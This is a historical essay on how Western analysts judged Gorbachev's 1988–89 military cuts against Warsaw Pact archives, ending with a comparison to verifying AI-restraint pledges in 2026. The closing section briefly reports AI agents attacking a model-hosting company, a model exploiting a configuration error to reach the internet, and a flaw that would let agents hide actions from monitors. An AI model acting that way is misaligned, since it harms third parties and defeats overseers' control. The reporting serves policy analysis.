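This is a real success, but a forecast about spending was little help in judging what would happen to tanks in East Germany. Moscow could have cut its budget by buying fewer missiles or closing bases in Siberia, with little difference to NATO's commanders. MacEachin also chose which of his office's papers to cite, although the CIA had declassified them and critics could read them.

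Outside economists partly supported him. A panel that reviewed the CIA's work for the House intelligence committee in 1991 criticized how the agency compared Soviet and American output, but found most of its reports on the Soviet economy up to 1988 "accurate, illuminating, and timely". So the agency understood the economic pressure on Gorbachev fairly well, but it did not foresee that he would respond by giving up the forces his generals valued most without asking for anything in return.

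### February 1989: a smaller army with the same habits

After Gorbachev's speech, the agencies wrote that Soviet decisions had "necessitated a dramatic alteration in our forecast". In the CIA's February 1989 estimate, they explained that they had expected the Soviet ground forces to grow gradually. They now thought that 25 years of growth had ended and that the army might well shrink by more than Gorbachev had announced. They changed their forecast because of his speech and the budget cuts that followed in January, when most of the withdrawals were still only promises.

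In the same estimate, the agencies judged that the Soviets would "remain committed to the offensive as the preferred form of operations in wartime". This was consistent with their belief that Gorbachev mainly wanted to save money, since a government that needs a cheaper army does not necessarily want a different way of fighting. The party had changed the sociopolitical part of doctrine, but the agencies had seen no comparable change in the General Staff's part. They said so directly about nuclear war, and they did not expect to see evidence of basic change in the structure of Soviet nuclear forces until the mid-to-late 1990s.

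The analysts judged it "highly likely" that Moscow would shift more money from defense to the civilian economy during the 1991–95 plan. They thought "sufficiency" would "probably" last. They admitted "considerable uncertainty" about how durable Gorbachev's military initiatives would be, because so much depended on whether the economy recovered. The DIA's director thought even the forecast of a shift in spending was too hopeful.

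### April 1989: two opposite reasons for doubt

Two months later the agencies considered the wider question of Soviet policy toward the West, and this time they disagreed. In a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, they attributed the view that Moscow wanted a breathing space to "some analysts" and the view that it had changed for good to "other analysts", without identifying either group further.

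In February, readers could see that the dissent came from the DIA. In this passage, the agencies did not attach either view to a named official, so a policymaker could quote whichever he preferred as the opinion of American intelligence. The archive treats the first view as a summary of what Scowcroft and his deputy, Robert Gates, believed. They may well have agreed with it, but both men were in the White House by then, and the agencies were describing a disagreement among analysts.

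In the same month, the CIA's *Rising Political Instability Under Gorbachev* (1989) gave the administration a different reason for caution. According to the paper, Gorbachev had "opened Pandora's box", the Soviet system was less stable than at any time since Stalin's purges of the 1930s, and his hold on power was far from certain. Possible outcomes included a conservative retreat from reform and a reactionary coup. Historians who have reprinted extracts for teaching think the paper may have helped persuade the administration to move slowly. By that autumn, according to MacEachin, the CIA called Gorbachev's chances of controlling the process "doubtful at best".

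Analysts who suspected that Moscow was seeking a breathing space worried that the reforms would succeed and leave the Soviet Union richer but as hostile as before. Those who wrote about instability worried that the reforms would fail and bring down Gorbachev, who had ordered the cuts. Either worry could lead an official to conclude that the United States should wait, but helping Gorbachev would seem dangerous to an official with the first worry and urgent to one with the second.

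### April 1990: "convincing indicators"

By late summer 1989, analysts had moved somewhat from the February position. After three meetings in August, the National Intelligence Council reported, in a paper it labeled speculative, that Soviet strategy and doctrine were "clearly changing" under new political instructions and economic pressure, though their final shape was "not yet discernible". The analysts were trying to imagine Europe in the late 1990s, after a CFE treaty. They expected changes in Western Europe to cause the United States more direct difficulty than changes in the East, barring an upheaval in Eastern Europe, which began within three months.

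In November 1989 the council wrote that the unilateral cuts were consistent with the Soviet claim to a more defensive doctrine. In the key judgments of an April 1990 memorandum, which the CIA later published, the agencies called the cuts in Central Europe and Moscow's CFE proposals "convincing indicators of Soviet intent to cut their military burden". They still said only that the same evidence was "consistent with" a defensive turn in doctrine.

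The body of the memorandum went further than its key judgments, describing the Soviet CFE proposal as one of the most convincing indicators so far that Soviet military doctrine was itself becoming defensive. The difference is considerable, because cuts can be as consistent with an offensive doctrine that Moscow can no longer afford as with a defensive one. An official who read only the key judgments would have come away with a weaker verdict on doctrine.

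The agencies had good reason to give so much weight to the proposals, which would cut the Warsaw Pact's tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals from nearly 50,000 in 1988 to 20,000. Moscow had also agreed that the United States could station 30,000 more troops in Europe than the Soviet Union could. The agencies thought such cuts would leave the Pact unable to carry out the old offensive, so a General Staff that still hoped to launch it would have wanted to avoid such a treaty.

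Money was still one of two motives for the proposals, and the agencies named both in the same sentence. In reaching their military conclusion, they also assumed that the Soviet Union would destroy the surplus equipment, but the army sent most of it beyond the Urals.

### What allied ministers worried about

On the day Gorbachev spoke in New York, the American envoy Paul Nitze was meeting Italian ministers in Rome. According to the embassy's report, published by the National Security Archive, Defense Minister Valerio Zanone complained that it was hard to maintain support for military spending because parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat". Nitze wanted the West to put full pressure on Gorbachev to negotiate about conventional forces, but doubted that talks would be easy or quick.

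The archive finds it striking that Nitze talked as if he had not heard about the Soviet withdrawals, but he may not have, since the two events took place on the same day. Zanone's complaint is more revealing because he was worried about what voters believed, whether or not the Soviet army had changed. Giulio Andreotti, the foreign minister, hoped that Bush would keep to Reagan's position in the talks on long-range nuclear weapons and complete an agreement to halve them.

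Neither these ministers nor William Waldegrave, who welcomed the cuts in a written answer to the British Parliament, was giving an intelligence assessment. A defense minister trying to protect his budget had an interest in stressing the remaining threat, and Waldegrave's answer does not show what the Joint Intelligence Committee was telling the British government in private. Public statements from West Germany and NATO call for the same caution, because a government's public welcome for a Soviet cut reveals little about how its analysts rated the divisions that stayed.

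The American record is much fuller but also has gaps. Fischer's volume contains only US documents, and the CIA released some of the military ones only in part. The volume includes only the key judgments of the September 1989 estimate of warning time and the November 1989 memorandum on the reorganized Soviet forces, so it lacks the detailed evidence behind some of the most important conclusions.

Washington and its allies disagreed mostly about how quickly to relax. In February 1989 US analysts warned that a friendlier Soviet Union would make it harder for NATO to hold a tough line in negotiations. In September they reported that West European leaders and voters already saw a smaller threat, and forecast that European governments would keep cutting their forces beyond what a CFE treaty required. But they did not expect NATO to fall apart, noting that most people still wanted to belong to the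 alliance even in the countries with the strongest antinuclear feeling.

### What Congress made of it

Members of Congress were as divided as the analysts. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat who became one of the CIA's leading critics, called Gorbachev's speech "the most astounding statement of surrender in the history of ideological struggle", but the House Armed Services Committee was more cautious.

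The committee also had to consider what the United States should do with its own forces, while intelligence analysts only had to judge what the Soviet army was doing. The committee advised against any step that would be harder to undo than Moscow's. This was a more practical guide than the April estimate because legislators could follow it without deciding which group of analysts was right about Gorbachev.

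### The 1989 review and the argument over a lost year

Gorbachev met Reagan and President-elect Bush on Governors Island on the day of his speech. Bush told him that he did not intend to stall but "would need a little time to review the issues". On 15 February 1989 Bush ordered a review of policy toward the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. According to Fischer, the review took longer than expected for political and bureaucratic reasons, and the new team soon split between those who wanted to open talks with Gorbachev at once and those who doubted him.

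Scowcroft was the leading doubter. He remembered how the hopes of détente had ended in the 1970s, and he thought Gorbachev might be more dangerous than earlier Soviet leaders because each of them had eventually done something aggressive that dispelled the West's wishful thinking. He opposed an early summit because, he later wrote, a meeting without a concrete agreement to sign would produce only good feelings, which Moscow would use to weaken Western resolve.

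The new estimates can hardly have caused this caution, because Bush ordered the review before the agencies had finished their February paper, and Scowcroft's doubts were years old. But the majority's view suited a policy of waiting. If Gorbachev was cutting his army because he could not afford it, he would probably keep cutting whatever Washington did, and the United States did not need to make concessions in return.

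The National Security Archive argues that Bush's delay lost at least a year of dramatic arms reductions that a more forthcoming policy could have secured. Its main examples are START, the treaty to halve long-range nuclear weapons, and the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons. The two sides signed START only in 1991. Bush ordered the withdrawal that autumn, and Gorbachev immediately matched it. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, also criticized the delay, calling his chapter on early 1989 "Washington Fumbles". Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev called his "The Lost Year".

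Fischer gives a kinder account, in which Bush and his advisers had reason to be skeptical, gradually convinced themselves that Gorbachev was ready to compromise, demanded large concessions in return for cooperation, and were pleasantly surprised when he made them. Fischer was a CIA historian writing for a conference that Bush's presidential center had helped to organize, so he had some reason to be generous. The archive relies heavily on memoranda by Gorbachev's advisers, which are good evidence of what Gorbachev wanted but weaker evidence that he could have made his generals accept a finished treaty a year earlier.

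The charge is weakest for conventional forces. The CFE talks opened in March 1989, while the review was still under way, and produced a treaty in 20 months. The treaty's terms also favored NATO so heavily that a president who moved faster might have got a worse deal.

The case is stronger for long-range nuclear weapons, though the archive's account shows that the delays began earlier. Gorbachev had hoped to sign START with Reagan in 1988, but Reagan's defense secretary and national security adviser wanted to go slowly, and the US Navy's position on cruise missiles carried by submarines held up the talks. The treaty was not signed until 1991, well after Bush had started dealing with Gorbachev directly, so the review can account for only part of the delay.

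Short-range nuclear weapons are the hardest case to judge. Bush could in principle have withdrawn them in 1989, because he didn't need a treaty to do it. But NATO kept them largely to offset the Soviet tank armies in East Germany, most of which were still there that spring. By the autumn of 1991, Soviet troops had left Hungary, the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, and giving up the weapons carried far less risk.

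Waiting also did harm that was not limited to any one treaty. Bush and Gorbachev did not meet again until Malta in December 1989, a year after Governors Island. The National Security Archive believes that by then Gorbachev was losing the ability to deliver what he had offered. Yazov's resistance over the three naval divisions in 1991 gives this view some support.

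## What do records opened since 1991 show about who was right?

Polish, Czech and German archives have opened many of their Warsaw Pact files since 1991. Historians can now read some records of Soviet staff exercises and of what Soviet marshals told their allies in private, neither of which Western analysts could observe in 1989. These files, and the memories of officers who worked on the plans, suggest that Soviet planning for the first weeks of a war did become defensive, and that the change began before Gorbachev took power. The generals still meant to counterattack after this defensive phase, and they resisted parts of Gorbachev's policy.

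The Soviet war plans remain closed. In February 1991, when the Pact's ministers dissolved its military bodies, Moscow had them agree not to pass the alliance's documents to outsiders, according to the historian Kramer's *Commentary on Soyuz-75 and Shchit-88 Military Exercise Documents*. Poland kept that promise until 2005, when it began moving about 1,700 files to a public archive. Most of the surviving documents concern exercises. Kramer warns against calling them war plans, because Moscow kept its plans to itself and would have sent orders to its allies only once a war began. His claim seems too strong for East Germany, where a few officers helped draft real plans for their own armies.

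### What Akhromeyev told Polish officers

In the spring of 1988 Marshal Akhromeyev, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, lectured at the Polish General Staff's college. His listeners would have had to carry out the doctrine, so he had less reason to please Western opinion than when he spoke in Washington. Akhromeyev (1988), in *The Current State of Soviet Military Doctrine*, told them the doctrine was defensive because the Soviet Union would not start a war. He said people sometimes confused this with the separate question of how its forces would fight once a war had begun. He saw no contradiction between a defensive doctrine and forces that would have to defend at first but would later act "vigorously and decisively", especially in the counterattack.

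Akhromeyev described a real change. Soviet planners had previously treated defense as secondary, and now they regarded it as equal to attack. In their new view, a war in Europe would usually open with a large defensive operation. Akhromeyev thought the forces nearest the border could generally repel an attack alone but would need additional forces for a counteroffensive. He also said that Soviet troops would spend half of their 1988 training time on defense, which supports the Soviet newspaper report of the previous December.

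Much of the lecture dealt with practical difficulties. Akhromeyev wanted a main defensive belt 20 to 25 kilometers deep and a second belt behind it, for a total depth of 40 to 60 kilometers. But the army had changed its organization since the Second World War without changing the layout of its defenses, and it had assigned no forces to the second belt. Staff exercises in East Germany that March had shown that commanders needed to prepare more thoroughly. A division needed two days to prepare a basic defense and five or six to complete it. The General Staff still had to revise the combat manual and the training programs.

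The army's concern about who would man the second belt suggests that it was really planning a defense. But it would also have needed good defenses if it meant to hold for a few weeks and then attack, which is what Akhromeyev described. He wanted to turn the war around "within a few weeks", whereas the Red Army had needed half a year in 1941. His model was Kursk in 1943, where Soviet troops wore down the German attack from prepared defenses and then began a huge offensive.

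He was vague about how far a counterattack would go. He said it would probably end once the situation was stable and Soviet forces had seized "the frontier". In the English version, translated from a Polish text, this sounds like restoring the old border. But he had just said that seizing "the frontiers" would permit further operations, and an army does not normally speak of seizing its own border. If he meant some other line on the map, the counterattack could have ended well inside West Germany.

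Akhromeyev also rejected "non-provocative defense", a Western European proposal for armies that could defend themselves but could not launch large offensives. He objected that its supporters relied on nuclear weapons for retaliation. He expected force levels to fall only if NATO's fell too. He said that the socialist countries would not insist on greater security than the West had but "will not settle for less".

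In July 1988 he told reporters at the Pentagon that coming changes would make Soviet strategy for a non-nuclear war in Europe "purely defensive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). He had told the Polish officers that defense alone could not destroy an enemy completely, so the army must go over to the offensive. He may have been describing existing policy to the Poles and promising the reporters a later reform. Even so, an American who took his public words literally would have expected a larger change than the one he had explained to his allies.

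### From Soyuz-75 to Shchit-88

The Polish archive released papers from two exercises: Soyuz-75, held in Poland in March 1975, and Shchit-88, held in the northwest of the country in June 1988.

| | Soyuz-75 | Shchit-88 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the war | Unprovoked NATO attack | NATO commanders wreck peace talks while Pact countries face unrest |
| Task of Pact forces | Advance quickly through northern West Germany | Mobilize, then defend |
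| Nuclear weapons | Heavy use by both sides | None in the Polish papers, which end before the fighting |
| Polish troops | Under a Polish-led front | Under a Soviet-dominated front |

The exercise Soyuz-75 was typical of its time. In *Comments on and Contextualisation of Polish Documents*, the German military historian Bange used an online map to locate its misspelled villages and found them along the route of a Polish plan from 1969. He also used East German files on Soyuz-83, which he considers the high point of the offensive series. In that exercise, Pact troops attacked from the beginning and covered 240 kilometers in nine days, reaching the Dutch town of Enschede and Koblenz on the Rhine. In *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s*, Heuser (1993) also found in East German archives that exercises had long aimed to reach the Channel within a few days.

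The scenario for Shchit-88 was very different. The political leaders of "Blue" (NATO) were willing to negotiate, but their generals provoked a confrontation. In the "Red" countries, some people resisted the draft, food was short in the Polish city of Wrocław, and few believed their side could win. The papers end after both sides have reached full readiness and Red's leaders have made a last appeal for peace.

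The specialists whom the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, asked to comment on these papers agreed that Pact thinking had changed. They disagreed about what else the papers proved:

- **Siegfried Lautsch**, formerly head of operations for East Germany's 5th Army, considered the change unmistakable. But Lautsch (2010), in *Comments on Polish documentary material regarding SOYUZ 75 and SHCHIT 88*, also thought that the papers were probably briefing material for important visitors, because they gave no details of the exercise's phases.
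- **A. Ross Johnson**, an American specialist on the Pact's armies, called the scenario "defeatist" and wondered whether Polish officers were warning that Soviet generals might defy Gorbachev. According to Johnson, in *Commentary*, the exercise covered only mobilization.
- **Mark Kramer** found from an East German briefing that the exercise continued after the Polish papers stop, and that staffs practiced defending a front in the first period of a war. He took this to imply a later counteroffensive.
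- **Oliver Bange** suspected that the Polish army wanted to look loyal and useful at a time when Moscow distrusted it.

Kramer is probably right about the scope of Shchit-88, because he had a separate source for the part missing from the Polish papers. He is less convincing about its cause. Gorbachev's adviser Georgii Shakhnazarov warned him in May 1988 that senior officers were resisting a defensive strategy, and Kramer regards the exercise as evidence that Gorbachev then got "prompt results". But it began within weeks of the warning, and Pact staffs normally planned their exercises the year before. The Berlin declaration of May 1987 is a more likely cause, though someone could have rewritten the political scenario late.

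The Soviet general in charge of Shchit-88 complained afterwards that commanders had been "formalistic, harried, and careless", while East German, Czechoslovak and Polish generals praised the exercise. The Wilson Center's *CWIHP e-Dossier No. 20* (2010) presents this as a sharp split. But the Soviet general's complaints were about staff work, so they do not show that he disliked the defensive scenario.

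### Vltava-89

The Czechoslovak army and the Soviet forces in Czechoslovakia held the staff exercise Vltava-89 from 22 to 26 May 1989, three months after US agencies wrote that the Soviets still preferred the offensive in wartime. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Czechoslovak Description of “Vltava-89” Exercise* (1989) lists the staffs' tasks, which were to prepare a defense, repel an attack before they had finished mobilizing, hold the border zone, and then launch a counterstrike by the whole front.

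Participants in the exercise struggled to decide when to counterattack under the new doctrine. In a second stage of just over two days, both sides used nuclear weapons and the staffs practiced destroying enemy forces that had broken through. This helped them recover "somewhat lost practical skills" in directing nuclear strikes. The record's editors exaggerated what the Czechoslovak officers reported when they wrote that the staffs no longer knew how to simulate the release of nuclear weapons.

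Vltava-89 is good evidence that the defensive opening was not staged only for foreigners, because no foreigners were watching. It also suggests that the instructors at the General Staff's academy were more honest than the visiting members of Congress believed, since the exercise they showed in August followed much the same course. The Czechoslovak record does not give the depth of the counterstrike, so it does not show whether ground forces would have stopped at the border, as the instructors claimed.

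### When did the war plans change?

Lautsch gives the most direct testimony about actual war plans. His 5th Army would have fought in the north of East Germany under a Soviet front commander. *Kämpfen können, um nicht kämpfen zu müssen* ("being able to fight so as not to have to fight"; Lautsch 2021), a paper for the German defense ministry, describes three versions of the army's plan.

| Year | Task of the 5th Army | Details |
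|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Defend or attack | The attack was to cross Lower Saxony and pass the Weser in 5 to 7 days |
| 1985 | Defend and restore the border | Most troops moved closer to the border |
| 1988 | Defend and restore the border | Three divisions held about 150 km, each covering 40 to 45 km instead of 30 to 35 |

The planners of 1983 also thought they might attack first if they had reliable evidence that NATO was about to attack. A mistaken Soviet warning could therefore have started the war.

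Lautsch argues that Gorbachev did not cause the change of 1985, because the planning began before he took office. Bange supports him with an East German report that Akhromeyev advised the country's leaders in December 1984 to concentrate on defense. Lautsch thinks Soviet planners no longer believed they could win a large war in Europe, and cites the cost of the war in Afghanistan, unrest in Poland, American sanctions, and the US Army's new plans for striking deep behind the front. East German leader Erich Honecker had also complained that Pact exercises let the enemy advance 100 kilometers or more into his country.

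A Polish directive of August 1986 fits this date less well, because it still had Polish troops attacking into northern Germany and Denmark. Bange suggests several explanations, including that Moscow had not told the Poles or that they were reluctant to change. He also thinks the plans shown to most officers may have differed from the real ones.

In 1983 the regimental commanders of East Germany's 5th Army had instructions only for the defensive plan and would have learned about the attack during mobilization. Lautsch ranked above them, but he too could have been unaware of an attack option in 1985 if the Soviet General Staff was keeping one to itself. He also had no part in the 1988 plan, because he had moved to a training post in 1987. He writes that Soviet forces in East Germany had already begun to dissolve or withdraw combat units when the 5th Army drew up that plan, but Gorbachev announced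 the withdrawals only in December 1988. Lautsch may have misdated the plan or described a later version.

General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeyev until the mid-1980s, gave a different picture in a 1993 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He described a three-volume General Staff study of war to the full depth of Europe, some 1,200 kilometers. The first operation was a counteroffensive meant to advance 500 kilometers in five to seven days. The army expected to lose half its tanks, and half of what remained would have outrun its supplies. By the spring of 1987, he said, many in the General Staff thought they finally had everything they needed for such a war. That December Gorbachev signed the treaty abolishing the missiles that had made the strategy possible. Batenin said Gorbachev had a copy of the study but never read it.

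Lautsch and Batenin could both be right. The 5th Army stood at the border, and Soviet planners could have ordered it just to defend while they prepared fresh armies to attack through or past it. Akhromeyev described a similar sequence in his lecture. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the Pact gave up plans to attack at the very start of a war, but much weaker evidence that it gave up the deep counteroffensive.

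### How far did the generals resist?

In May 1988 the Pact's commander, Marshal Kulikov, reported to its political leaders on the alliance's plans for the next five years. Shakhnazarov saw that the report contradicted the Berlin declaration, which the leaders had signed a year before. *Comments from Georgy Shakhnazarov on Viktor Kulikov's Report* (Shakhnazarov, 1988) notes that Kulikov recommended more shock-assault units, whose main purpose was not defense, as well as forward stocks of fuel and ammunition in Hungary and Bulgaria and more airstrips. Seven months later Gorbachev promised to withdraw assault units from Eastern Europe.

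After the United Nations speech, Gorbachev denied four times that the military had opposed the cuts. The Los Angeles Times' *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed* reported that American experts almost unanimously believed he had won a bitter fight. Records from inside the government suggest that he at least expected trouble. In *Anatoly Chernyaev Diary*, his aide Chernyaev (1988) described him as "clearly nervous" when he raised the subject with the Politburo on 3 November. Gorbachev had rehearsed it three days earlier with four foreign policy advisers, including the foreign minister.

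Gorbachev told the Politburo that Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, and Yuri Maslyukov, the head of economic planning, had asked why the country needed such a big army, and that ordinary people were asking too. Ryzhkov and Maslyukov had to find the money for the civilian economy, so their question supports the American view that economic need came first. But Gorbachev was also trying to persuade his colleagues, and may have chosen the argument they would find hardest to reject.

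The Politburo returned to the subject on 27 and 28 December. According to the National Security Archive's *Politburo Session* (1988), it now had proposals, perhaps still a first draft, from the defense ministry, the foreign ministry and the KGB for carrying out what Gorbachev had announced. The speech had covered much more than tanks, but if planning for the cuts was at the same stage, Soviet spokesmen who contradicted each other in early 1989 may have had no settled plan to describe. Gorbachev was pleased with the effect abroad. According to the Wilson Center's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee* (1988), he said that the initiatives had "pulled the rug" from under opponents.

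### Scoring the Western judgments

| Western judgment | Score |
|---|---|
| The cuts are real | Right |
| Economic need is the main motive | Probably right |
| NATO will have much more warning | Right, though nobody can check the number of days |
| The Soviets still prefer the offensive in wartime | Out of date for the start of a war, plausible for later |
| The Warsaw Pact will be formidable through the 1990s | Wrong |
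| Only the political side of doctrine is defensive | Right about the counteroffensive, too sweeping about the opening of a war |
| Gorbachev wants to influence Western opinion | Right, but not his only aim |
| The whole change is a deception | Wrong for the army in Europe |

The National Security Archive's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) shows that American analysts already took economic need into account when interpreting Soviet policy in October 1987. They believed that Gorbachev blamed Brezhnev for lacking the courage to choose between military and civilian needs.

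No open record confirms that an attack would have taken 40 to 50 days to prepare. Akhromeyev's statement that a counteroffensive needed additional forces supports the reasoning behind that figure, since many of those forces would have had to come from the western Soviet Union. Lautsch's account also supports it, because divisions covering 40 kilometers or more each would have had trouble concentrating for an attack.

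The agencies underestimated how much Soviet plans for the opening of a war had changed. Lautsch later served in the West German army and found that senior NATO experts did not know about the change, undervalued it or did not want to think about it. But the analysts were right not to infer the change from defensive training alone, because that training would also have prepared troops for Akhromeyev's counteroffensive.

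The agencies' largest error was political. In September 1989 they still assumed that the East European armies would fight. Fifteen months earlier, the Polish organizers of the exercise Shchit-88 had included draft resistance and public despair in their scenario. An analyst who had read it might have doubted the Pact's future sooner, although the papers also describe the Polish army itself as disciplined and loyal.

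William Scott's claim in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the doctrine was defensive only in its political aims has held up better than his suspicion that the new policy was mainly for show. Within weeks of Scott's article, Akhromeyev drew almost the same distinction between political aims and the manner of fighting. The skeptics were also right that senior officers would protect what they could. None of the records described here shows a plan to fake the cuts or to restore the old forces later. This is only moderate evidence that no such plan existed, because Moscow has not opened the files where one would be.

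### Tanks and laboratories

The Soviet government deceived the West far more successfully about biological weapons. It signed the 1972 convention that banned developing, producing or stockpiling them, then secretly expanded its program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes founded in the early 1970s. The program continued under Gorbachev.

Western governments had grounds for suspicion. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak, while Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors repeated that explanation in 1988 to American scientists, some of whom found it plausible. Outsiders could not prove either explanation.

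In October 1989 US agencies correctly concluded that the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe was real. That same month Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and truthfully described the Soviet biological weapons program. The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow in 1990, and Soviet officials denied the allegations. Experts from the two countries visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts were evasive. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. The same year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program had existed.

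Western analysts could count tanks because an army needs thousands of them, along with crews, spare parts and fuel, and keeps them in known garrisons. A biological program needs much less space and far fewer people. Its fermenters can also make vaccines or pesticides, and its institutes look like ordinary laboratories from the air. It doesn't need large stockpiles if it can produce an agent quickly when war threatens.

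The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the 1987 missile treaty and the CFE treaty, had no inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Analysts would probably have seen tanks if they had been there, so finding none was useful evidence, whereas finding no biological weapons was almost no evidence that they did not exist. Analysts also could not infer from the Soviet record on tanks that Moscow was complying on biological weapons, because Moscow kept the promises that the West could check but broke its promise on biological weapons, which the West could not check.

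## What does the case teach about judging a rival's declared restraint in AI?

A promise to hold back in AI could turn out like the Soviet promise on tanks or like the one on biological weapons. Companies train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, in buildings that outsiders can find. But a small team can do some of the research that improves those models on ordinary-looking computers, and a finished model is a file that can be copied. Companies and governments made several declarations about restraint or control in 2026, but outsiders could confirm much less about them than NATO could about the Soviet withdrawals from East Germany.

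### What outsiders could confirm in 2026

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, paused part of its training twice. In August it said it had stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller training continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. In July the company's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

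In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the pause lasted 11 days. Training had therefore been running again for 22 days, twice the length of the pause, when OpenAI made the announcement.

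The dates of both pauses come from OpenAI. Outsiders had better evidence about its security than about the pauses. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that test AI systems for dangerous behavior, reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They tested how well OpenAI could contain its models, so their review could not show whether training had stopped.

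Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, announced a delay in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, starts from the claim that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay's passage on pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks", from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its makers intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

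A skeptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But it also cites better evidence than the essay: Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October, listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. A false statement there would have exposed the company to legal penalties, so the blogger believed that Anthropic had postponed something, though the dates still came from Anthropic itself.

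The White House accord of 29 September was a different sort of promise. President Donald Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it is voluntary, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. Each company promised four things:

- internal controls that monitor its models
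- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives the findings

Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes much of the accord, including a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Outsiders can read the accord and see who signed it. But none of its four commitments limits how large a model a company may train, or how soon, so a company could keep all of them and still race its rivals.

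On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and would aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders should be able to check whether a company names an auditor, but will find it harder to judge the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in strict rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Gorbachev's promise of "clearly defensive" divisions was also hard to judge until Western analysts worked out for themselves what to count.

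The declaration by the United States and China was vaguer still. In late September the White House said the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's word for AI in general. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims the secretary, Scott Bessent, gave for the talks: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods of testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and creating a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. These might all be useful, but none would oblige either country to slow down.

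Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The Warsaw Pact's leaders, by contrast, had signed a text in 1987. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's version, in which Xi says the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". That quotation does not mention military decisions. Outsiders could confirm that the leaders had met and that both governments liked the phrase "human control", but not that both had promised the same thing.

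### Counting chips, power and buildings

NATO's analysts trusted tank counts more than speeches. The closest equivalent to a tank in AI is an advanced chip, because only a few companies can make the best ones and a very large training run needs tens of thousands. If each chip, with its share of the networking and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, then 100,000 draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. A new site of that size needs a large grid connection, cooling equipment and many months of construction, and satellites can see most of this.

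Governments also have sales records. The United States licenses some sales of advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, so American officials know how many they have approved. They know less about chips that are smuggled or made in China. The licensed total is therefore a minimum, and a rival who treats it as China's whole stock will underestimate China's strength.

Even a perfect count of a rival's chips would not show how they were being used. A Soviet tank in East Germany threatened NATO whatever its crew was doing that day, but a chip can train a new model one week and run an existing one for customers the next, and it looks the same from outside.

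Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to check how chips are used. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues (2025) consider several possible agreements and how states could verify each. They start from the premise that governments may be unwilling to sign an agreement if they cannot tell whether others are keeping it. The Soviet case supports this premise, since NATO gained most from the CFE treaty where it could count and inspect.

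In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND paper about AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

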